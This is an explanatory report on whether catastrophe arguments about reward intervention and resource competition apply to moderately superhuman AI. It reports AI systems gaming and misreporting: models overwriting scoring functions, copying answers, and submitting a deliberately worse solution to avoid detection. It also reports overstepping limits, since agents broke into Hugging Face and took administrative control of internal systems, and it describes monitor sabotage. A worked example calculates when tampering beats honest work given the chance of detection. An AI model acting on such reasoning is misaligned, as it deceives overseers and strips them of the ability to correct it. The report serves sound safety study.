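# What catastrophe arguments imply for moderately superhuman AI

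## What are the two arguments, and how strong an AI do they assume?

For nearly two decades, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity without anyone intending it. Two of the best-known arguments concern what such an AI would try to control. In the first, it would seize the process that issues its reward, the signal from which it learned what to do. In the second, it would outcompete people for energy and materials. Both arguments usually concern an AI with overwhelming superiority, meaning an advantage so large that it would win almost any contest with all of humanity. A moderately superhuman AI beats the best people at many important tasks but could still lose a conflict with humanity or with other AIs, and it is not obvious how much of either argument applies to it.

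### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains software through feedback, without the designer spelling out how to do the task. The system tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the system so that it scores better next time. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* makes the usual comparison with a dog working out which actions lead to a treat.

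An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and reinforcement learning can produce misalignment in ordinary ways. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers chose the wrong reward, in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is fine. Another system learned to pick up shields in a virtual world with monsters, and kept picking them up in worlds without monsters.

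Reward intervention is a stranger failure because it requires neither kind of mistake. The AI acts on the process that issues its reward instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explained why this might happen in a 2022 article for The Conversation, using a thought experiment. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives that number as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that reward follows the number on the box or that it follows the number that reaches the camera. These numbers have always matched, but the agent can test the hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the reward written on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis.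 From then on, an agent that maximizes reward will care about what the camera sees and not about the state of the world.

The magic box rules out the reply that better designers would choose a better reward, because its reward is perfect and the agent still ends up with the wrong goal. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the general problem as confusing a message with what it refers to. People send a large reward to signal that something in the world is good. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can refute that conclusion. Five of the paper's six assumptions concern what the agent would believe, what it would test and what it could do in principle, and only the sixth concerns whether it could beat an opponent.

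### From the camera to every joule

An agent that holds a piece of paper in front of its own camera is defective but harmless, and its owner can take the paper away. It becomes dangerous when it acts to keep the paper there.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has only one goal, which is for its camera to see a 1 forever. Many things could interfere with that, including asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. Using more energy always raises the probability of success, perhaps by a minuscule amount, but never to certainty. An agent with other goals would normally stop once the gains became small and put its effort elsewhere, but this agent has no other use for the energy. This reasoning leads to the image of a fortress around the camera that uses all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none for growing food.

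That calculation leaves out what the agent risks by taking the energy. Collecting sunlight from an empty desert might carry almost no risk. Taking electricity that people depend on would start a conflict, and an agent that loses the conflict probably loses the camera too, in which case the attempt lowers *p*. An agent that is certain to win risks almost nothing, so the conclusion follows. An agent that might lose would still have a use for ever more energy, but there may well be a limit to what it would do to get it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a related point about goals in general. Control of the universe would help with nearly any goal, but it is so hard to get that pursuing it would be absurd for almost every human goal. It might be much easier for an AI to get, but how much easier is an empirical question that Grace finds the standard case does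 not answer.

The argument about competition for resources does not depend on the camera story, so someone who rejects the reward argument still has to deal with it. Bales and colleagues give the more common case for it, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Their example is an AI that wants only to prove mathematical theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the AI wants resources so that it can intervene in its reward, and this goal leads it to want an unusually large amount of them.

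### Where superiority comes in

Cohen and Hutter conclude that competition with AI would lead to extinction by leaving no energy for people, if an agent can gain that much power at all and if sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition. Cohen told Motherboard, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, that finite resources make competition unavoidable and that nobody should expect to win against something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn."

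The same premise runs through much of the wider debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. The catalog includes fourteen pessimistic chains, from twelve speakers, in which AI first becomes vastly more capable, then pursues its own objectives, and then displaces humanity. In six more, the intelligence gap itself does the work: people cannot control, negotiate with or contest an entity so far above them. Definitions of superintelligence often build the gap in. For Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, it is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further and includes economic, scientific and military capacities. An AI that substantially surpasses humanity in military capacity has more or less won the war before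 the argument starts. (Even then, Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, disputes that power plus misalignment is enough for catastrophe.)

Cohen (2022) sets the clearest threshold. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, he reserves the phrase "dangerously advanced AI" for an AI capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He argues that to kill everyone, an AI has to withstand people's attempts to stop it once they notice that something is wrong. If they cannot destroy it even with conventional weapons, it must have taken over strategically important infrastructure. Cohen does not expect merely human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create more advanced AI.

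The paper's sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. Under this definition, "sufficiently advanced" means "able to take over the world", so the claim that such an agent would beat humanity adds almost nothing. Cohen accepts this, and describes the assumption as effectively saying that his definition is coherent. He gives only a 5% chance that the assumption fails for at least 1% of the agents in question. He is far less sure that an advanced agent would weigh the costs and benefits of learning rationally, and gives a 40% chance that this assumption fails for at least 40% of them.

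This is a legitimate way to argue, since a claim about AIs that can take over the world may be true and important. But the definition shifts the difficulty to whether anyone will build such an AI, and how long after human-level AI. Cohen sets no upper limit on that delay. He estimates at least a 39% chance that an existential catastrophe *ever* happens, given that human-level AI arrives by 2070. People could live alongside weaker systems for a very long time without contradicting that estimate, and it provides little information about what those systems would do. Cohen does not comment on "merely Einstein-level agents".

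### Three ways to fall short

An AI could be much more capable than Einstein and still be unable to take over the world. Grace's essay therefore treats "superhuman" and "able to overpower humanity" as separate claims. Grace uses "superhuman" for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it remains to be shown whether such a system could defeat all humans together.

The AI's advantage might be small. Grace illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, among them. An entity somewhat smarter than von Neumann should therefore not expect to outbuild a whole society, since the relevant opponent is a civilization rather than a single person. A small advantage may also change what the AI has reason to do. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*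 says that an AI that wants control might just obey people while it is weak, and might make deals with them when it is roughly their equal.

The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a higher bar. It suggests watching for agents that can outdo even the most capable human *groups* at pursuing goals strategically in the real world, which takes persuasion, coalition building and planning over years. This is a better yardstick than "smarter than any person" because the AI's opponents would be groups, but it doesn't specify how much better the AI must be. A commenter on the post suspected that agents with good strategic reasoning would have only a limited edge at first, because the humans would be using plenty of other AI, and pointed out that a small agent on a laptop with little money would not defeat anyone. The reply was that the definition concerns action in a real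 situation, resources included, so the laptop agent would not qualify. This answers the objection but makes it harder to tell from an AI's abilities alone whether it meets the definition.

An advantage can also be **uneven**, far above human level in some areas and near or below it in others. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) considers an AGI (an AI with general abilities) that had the capabilities necessary for a world takeover "and only those". It would not count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous. Sotala suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as possible crucial capabilities. The level at which any of them becomes dangerous depends on the other side's defenses, so there is no fixed level to watch for. The level doesn't have to be superhuman, since whoever controls a nuclear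 power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

Finally, the advantage may be **contested**. An AI could outclass every unaided human and still be unable to count on victory, because other AIs of similar ability stand in its way or because people have good tools. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art, which would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. Software is easy to copy, and Bales and colleagues note that a large population of capable AIs might seize power collectively if they cooperate, even if no single one is extraordinary. If they don't cooperate, they may obstruct one another.

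An AI can fall short in one of these respects but not the others. A system might be far better than humans at hacking, only slightly better at planning, and have three rivals with the same abilities. We could accurately call it "moderately superhuman" without knowing how it could do harm.

### Decisive and major advantage

The usual term for the winning position is *decisive strategic advantage*. Sotala takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have secured domination in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. In policy debates, the holder of the advantage is often a country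 rather than the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, arguing that a lead of only months in AI could be decisive.

Sotala adds a lower threshold, *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The second term is needed because an AI can do terrible damage without winning. It might act too early, launch a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people, and then be defeated. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would not have had a decisive advantage on Bostrom's definition, because it would never have dominated anything.

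Sotala doubts that a rational AI would wait until victory was assured if there were several AIs. Each may fear that another will move first, and acting now with a poor chance of success can be better than waiting until the chance is even worse.

In these terms, Cohen's "dangerously advanced AI" has a decisive advantage. A moderately superhuman AI lacks one, but its definition allows it to have a major one. The two outcomes are also connected. Sotala points out that a catastrophe short of extinction could strain institutions and make long-term planning harder, so the next AI to slip out of control might do more damage than it otherwise could.

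## Would a moderately superhuman AI interfere with its own reward?

A moderately superhuman AI could have good reason to interfere with its reward but be unable to keep control of it. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, the AI has to beat humanity only at the end, when it defends what it has taken. Most of the earlier steps require roughly the reasoning ability of a capable person.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

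In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen names the two hypotheses from the magic-box thought experiment. Reward equals the number on the box under the distal model, and the number the camera records under the proximal model. Other models of this kind are possible, such as one where reward equals the number sent down a particular wire, but these two are enough for the argument.

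More data of the usual kind won't help the agent choose between the two models, because they predict exactly the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Only an experiment that makes the two numbers differ, like the one with the sheet of paper, can change the odds between the models.

One of the interviewers asked why developers couldn't hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. They would need some signal to tell it, such as a button they press whenever a reward is invalid. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This model also fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen allows that enough measures like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like people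 to look into it.

### Six assumptions, sorted by capability

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from these models to a catastrophe. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail for some share of the AIs in question. The table lists those estimates beside the capability each assumption seems to require.

| Assumption | What it requires of the AI | Cohen's estimate |
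|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Human-level reasoning | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Competent planning | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | A detailed picture of the real world, computers included | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
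| 4. Testing the two models costs it little | Ingenuity, a long future and, under supervision, discretion | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible with a rich enough set of actions | A wide range of actions | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6. It can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible | Enough superiority to beat humanity | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

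Cohen deliberately biased these figures towards human survival, so his real estimates of failure may be lower. The figures apply to AIs that could take over the world, and they assume that at least ten groups run such AIs without trying to avoid the assumptions. He gives a 10% chance that all of those AIs break at least one assumption. These are not direct estimates of how often the assumptions would fail for a weaker AI.

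Some of the assumptions require very little of an agent. Cohen's example for the first is an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds working out what earns points. Planning rationally about what to learn is also fairly ordinary. An agent with a long future and two plausible hypotheses should test them if the test takes little effort, but not if it has only five rewards left to collect and one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other. Cohen lists rational planning as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it, a pessimistic one that judges each action by the worst result any plausible model predicts and therefore avoids anything radically new.

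Whether the agent takes the proximal model seriously depends on its job. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records who won. A rational agent would spend no time on the complicated theory. But that theory adds little complexity once the agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras. Cohen expects very advanced agents to work in the real world, because they could pick out useful toy problems better than their operators could. That reason is weaker for a moderately superhuman AI, whose operators may still benefit a lot from keeping it in a narrow simulation.

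An agent's modest ability first matters when it tests what produces its reward. Using a sheet of paper takes almost no effort, but a supervised agent risks someone seeing the paper. Cohen's argument relies on brilliant agents finding experiments that take little effort, and a less brilliant agent might find only conspicuous ones. But the agent may not need to plan an experiment, because the developers run one by accident if a flaw in the scoring software rewards an exploit during training.

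An agent that has stopped learning can't use the result of any test. This is relevant to language models, since developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Cohen expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason.

The fifth assumption is more about the world than about the agent. Cohen thinks people could make it false by sealing an agent and its operator in a room and building the agent to care only about reward it receives before the door opens. The sixth assumption requires the agent to win a conflict with humanity, and how much a modest advantage would help is an empirical question. If the agent could still lose, the sixth assumption may not hold, and without it the agent has no secure, permanent control over its reward. The agent would still have an incentive to interfere, because that incentive depends on the first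 four assumptions.

An interviewer asked Cohen whether agents that were somewhat but not wildly advanced would cause similar problems. Cohen doubted it, because people would shut off an agent that did anything that looked bad, making interference a poor way to maximize long-term reward. That seems right for interference that people notice.

### When tampering pays

The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how much an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward depends on the chance of detection. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work and 1 per step for tampering with the reward process. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, so a reward one step away counts for 99% as much as a reward now. At each step of tampering, people detect it with probability *p*, and detection ends all reward permanently.

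Call the total value of tampering *V*, and the reward at each step *r*. The agent collects *r* now. With probability 1 − *p* it escapes detection and faces the same prospect at the next step, discounted by γ. So *V* = *r* + γ(1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to

*V* = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

Honest work carries no risk of detection, so its value is 0.8 / 0.01, or 80. Tampering is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.99*p*), where *p* is the probability of detection at each step. That is about 91 if *p* is 0.1%, so the agent should tamper, but only about 50 if *p* is 1%, so it should work honestly. The two options are equally valuable when *p* is about 0.25%, which gives roughly a 22% chance of getting caught within a hundred steps.

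The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the task is hard and honest work earns only 0.2, tampering is worthwhile up to a detection probability of about 4% per step. If the task is impossible and honest work earns nothing, tampering is worthwhile at any detection probability. Greater patience lowers the break-even point, to about 0.025% with γ at 0.999. An agent that cares only about the present step will tamper however likely detection is, because the punishment comes later. Cohen discusses such shortsightedness as a safeguard against takeover. It may well be one, but it wouldn't discourage an agent from tampering in a way it already knew.

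The agent can also do better by taking a smaller reward if that makes detection less likely. A tampered reward of 0.95 with a 0.1% chance of detection is worth about 86, which is more than either honest work or a perfect score that people catch 1% of the time. The example also depends heavily on the penalty. If people respond to detection by repairing the loophole and putting the agent back on honest tasks, the agent loses nothing by trying, and tampering is the better choice at every value of *p*.

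An AI with overwhelming superiority could push *p* to zero and hold it there. A moderately superhuman AI couldn't guarantee that, so its behavior would depend on how well people watch it and what they do when they catch it. (It might also gamble on a takeover to escape detection altogether, which is a different calculation.)

### Does a trained system pursue reward at all?

This argument assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects that premise in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target". If Turner is right, the argument fails for overwhelmingly superior AIs as well as moderately superhuman ones.

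The Hear This Idea interviewers explain this kind of objection with an analogy to dogs. Someone who gives a dog treats for tricks may end up with a dog that wants treats and raids the cupboard. But suppose a breeder instead picks the best performer from each litter of ten and breeds from it, generation after generation. The resulting dogs do the trick well, and none of them has learned that a selection process exists. On this view, reinforcement learning resembles breeding. Reward shapes the system from outside, and the system needn't represent reward or care about it.

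Cohen replies by returning to the agent that plays unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and then act to raise the score. Cohen argues that once the agent found that this strategy works in new settings, it would at least consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. Critics on Twitter answered that a person playing an unfamiliar game starts with expectations about what success looks like and updates them for that game. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same thing, because the information about success still arrives through some physical channel, which an agent can interfere with whether we describe it as wanting reward or wanting success.

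Cohen concedes that a narrow agent such as a chess program has an enormous bias towards the distal model, which he thinks amounts to the same thing as a critic's claim that the program just wants to win at chess. A good part of the dispute is therefore about the third assumption and which kinds of training produce such a bias.

Humans are a difficult case for Cohen because our brains learn partly from internal reward signals, yet most people don't devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, and points to sexual attraction, which begins before any experience that could have reinforced it. But his critics allow for a reward system that genes hard-wire into the brain, which might explain some instincts, so the example is weak evidence for his answer. The interviewers raised the related problem that evolution selected people for leaving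 descendants, yet few people pursue that as a goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test traits only on real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test how an agent would respond to sperm banks before any existed.

Cohen's case seems strong that a generally capable agent must be *able* to work out what a scoring process rewards and act on that. It is less clear that the agent would do so against its instructions. The claim that it would is a prediction about what training produces, and researchers can now test it.

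*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The research was done at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and blog posts in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. A model loyal to its developers should follow the leadership in both cases. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority,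 and it correctly identified that authority.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests that involved harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set the users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more suggestible.

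The 87% figure is close to the late copy's rate before it had read any fake documents, so the model was already behaving dishonestly without them. The documents showed that it would be honest if it thought the grader wanted honesty, which is arguably worse than if they had made an honest model dishonest. The tests cover only coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with context. Their method also can't show whether a model values reward in itself or as a way to protect some other goal. Still, Cohen would have predicted this result, and it is a problem for the view that trained systems never pursue reward.

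### Cheating by current models

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score by cheating on a task instead of solving it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function there. On one research task, it cheated at some point in every run.

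Unlike the boat that circled for points in the racing game, o3 could often tell what its designers wanted. When METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, reproduces METR's results on whether instructions reduced cheating in one task, with 20 runs for each wording. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack and 95% when told to use the method that the designer intended. With so few runs, the differences between these figures mean little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

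METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR measures ability by how long humans would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Anyone who hopes to identify a moderately superhuman AI by its test scores will have the same difficulty.

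The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one family of models as an exception, and another in which they cheated less. The difficulty of the task may matter more. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models real software problems in an environment built so that the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and often tried more specialized methods when simple ones failed. This fits the example above, where tampering becomes more attractive as honest reward falls. But Gui calls the behavior a shortcut that models learned from leaky training environments. METR also saw o3 repeatedly try to read answers that didn't exist. A habit would explain these cases at least as well as a calculation about reward.

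There is direct evidence that training can teach an AI to get reward by exploiting its environment, without the AI having to plan an experiment to discover that this works. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on OpenAI's investigation into a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. During one earlier training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their normal tools were missing or broken, and some received positive rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to access the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

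An AI that learns to cheat may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack drastically increased other bad behavior, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback removed the behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though nobody fully understands why and later work has found gaps. This matters for moderately superhuman AI because an AI that can't win by force is restrained mostly by the chance of detection, and sabotaging a monitor lowers that chance.

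Anthropic's system cards, the reports that it publishes about its models, contain further signs that models keep track of how their work will be graded. Højmark and colleagues summarize several:

- In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model had not put into words. The prompts hadn't mentioned grading either.
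- Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to hack differently from those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

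The Mythos case is the trade from the example, a slightly lower reward for a lower chance of detection.

### Cheating on a task and controlling the reward

In most of these cases, the model exploits a badly protected task. A model that copies the answer from a project's history satisfies the scoring process in a way the designers failed to block, much as the boat did, but it doesn't interfere with the process itself.

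A few cases go further. On one programming task, o3 replaced the function that scored its work with one that always returned a perfect score. On another, it redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer would return true. Both times, the model changed the process that produced its score, which is reward intervention on a small scale. However, as METR points out, models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so the behavior is evidence of what they learned in training. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models during training, including a plan to make a verification step always return true.

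None of the studies or system cards described here shows a model taking lasting control of its reward and defending it against correction. What current models have done is closer to one-off tampering. The closest case to lasting control comes from the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of agents worked together to find a general way to fool or tamper with a test's automated scorer, but they did not find one during the period investigated. The agents were being tested, not trained, so success would have changed their scores without bringing them any reward.

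That is roughly what one would expect from agents that have the incentive but lack the power. It's not very comforting, though, because developers have sometimes chosen the mild response to detection, under which tampering always benefits the agent. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months and eventually gained administrative control of it. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed, revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the agents had found another way to use the system to communicate.

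Harsher penalties can backfire because penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways that the monitor misses. METR warned about this in 2025 and suggested fixing the exploit instead of punishing the model. Detection has been fairly easy so far because models have often described their cheating in their written reasoning. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from how overt the bad behavior was, and said it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less of it.

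## Does competition for resources harm people while AI still needs them?

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that people would starve because an AI would use the energy they need to protect its reward. People would compete with it "for every joule of usable energy on Earth." But people build the power stations and keep them running. An AI that starved them would lose whatever work they did for it, and that loss could easily exceed the benefit of taking their energy.

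### The value of the last joule

Cohen and Hutter's claim requires an AI that can win the competition for resources. The AI must also always have a use for more energy, like the agent with the fortress around its camera.

An agent can always want more energy but want it only slightly. Suppose that half of Earth's energy would keep the camera safe with a probability of 99.9999%. The other half could then raise that probability by at most one in a million. If the agent were sure to win a fight over the other half, it might as well take it, but if the fight carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the camera, it should leave that energy alone, unless people are among the main threats to the camera.

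An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, by contrast, values the second half of the energy as much as the first, so it would accept almost a 50% chance of losing everything to get it. Both goals are insatiable in the ordinary sense, but only the paperclip goal makes a risky war over energy look attractive.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

Many people hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each will need the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines that hope with a model in which people and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources.

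| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ, capability | How much of what it wants the AI gets from each unit of resources |
| θ, independence | The fraction of that productivity the AI keeps without human labor, institutions and infrastructure |
| γ, cost of conflict | What people could make the AI lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its output with all the resources at full productivity |
| α, alignment | The weight the AI gives to people's well-being, from 0 to 1 |
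| x_h | The share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going |

(This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in the tampering example.)

Suppose an AI has no concern for people (α = 0) and, for now, that people can't impose costs on it. It can seize everything and work alone, with its productivity cut to the fraction θ, or it can leave people a share *x* and work at full productivity with the remaining 1 − *x*. Sharing is better for the AI only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never leave people more than 1 − θ, the fraction of its productivity that depends on them.

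People need more than x_h to be better off than before AI, and they need at least x̄ to keep doing the work that makes them useful. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if x_h and x̄ are both smaller than 1 − θ. Mohseni writes this as θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

That condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because an AI that is a hundred times as capable gains a hundred times as much both from cooperating with people and from working alone. A brilliant AI that can't run a power grid may have strong reasons to pay people, while a much less intelligent one with a full set of robots has no reason to.

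If AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, so x_h is 0.1. If x̄ is no larger than x_h, exchange can work until the AI's independence reaches 0.9. If AI only triples human productivity, x_h is a third and the limit falls to about 0.67. So the more productive AI makes people, the more independent it can become before exchange stops working, even if it doesn't care about them.

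### Needing people and treating them well

These limits show when a good deal is possible. Whether people get one depends on how much they would lose if bargaining broke down and on the AI's bargaining power, which in this model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments.

An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working, or just enough to stop them from ending the deal, whichever is more. Suppose that keeping people working takes 5% of resources, that AI has made them ten times as productive, and that ending the deal would make them lose half of what they had before AI. They would end up with about 62% of their former well-being, even if the AI couldn't function without them.

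Competition for resources can harm people while AI still needs them. In one illustrative path that Mohseni follows, with productivity tripled, a deal that is good for people remains possible until the AI's independence from them reaches about 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power grows along the same path, and people fall below their old standard of living when its independence is only about 0.34.

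Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. Bargaining succeeded 99.6% of the time when the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm a breakdown would do to people were all low, and 4% of the time when all three were high. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. They suggest that a moderately superhuman AI could be fairly safe to trade with if all three are low. But an AI that would lose a war might still have strong bargaining power, because it could be far faster and more patient than the people it negotiates with.

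### The costs people can impose

People's ability to damage the AI gives them a second source of leverage, which adds to the first. An AI that could still lose a conflict might leave people more than their work is worth to it. Without alignment, people can stay above their old standard of living only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h.

If x_h stays at 0.1 and the AI is 95% independent, its dependence on people gives them leverage of only 0.05, which is too little. If people could also destroy a tenth of what the AI would produce with everything at its disposal, their leverage would be 0.15, and the AI would prefer a settlement that leaves them better off than before. If the AI were fully independent, people's leverage would come only from the threat of destruction, so γ would have to exceed 0.1.

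Capability matters again here because γ measures damage as a fraction of the AI's output, so the same damage matters less to a more productive AI. If people can destroy two units of output, γ is 0.2 when κ is 10 but only 0.02 when κ is 100. At full independence, a γ of 0.2 is enough to protect people, but 0.02 is not.

Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement as mutualism if it rests on threats alone, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. γ is zero in the paper's other results. That simplification is reasonable for an overwhelmingly superior AI, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes an AI that people could beat.

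Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that people will lose both kinds of leverage as AI improves. Mohseni's main reasons are that AI may learn to do all human work and that robots may take over the supply chain for computing. But the model would work equally well if people kept finding new tasks that AI couldn't do without them.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they stay above their old standard of living only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of whatever it wants. In return it gets their well-being, which the model sets at about 0.63 for life before AI, multiplied by however much the AI cares. That gives a lower bound on alignment:

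α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the case where x_h is 0.1.

| Capability κ | Lower bound on alignment, however the two sides bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units in which one measures the AI's goal against human well-being. The upward trend does not depend on the units. (The requirement also applies to every AI with substantial resources, since variants that keep more for themselves may spread faster.)

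The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people who are just getting by. The paperclip AI fits this premise if greater capability means more paperclips per joule. The agent guarding its camera doesn't, even though it always wants more energy, because greater capability brings it closer to certainty and makes the next joule nearly worthless. On this model, a slight concern for people would stop it from taking their last tenth.

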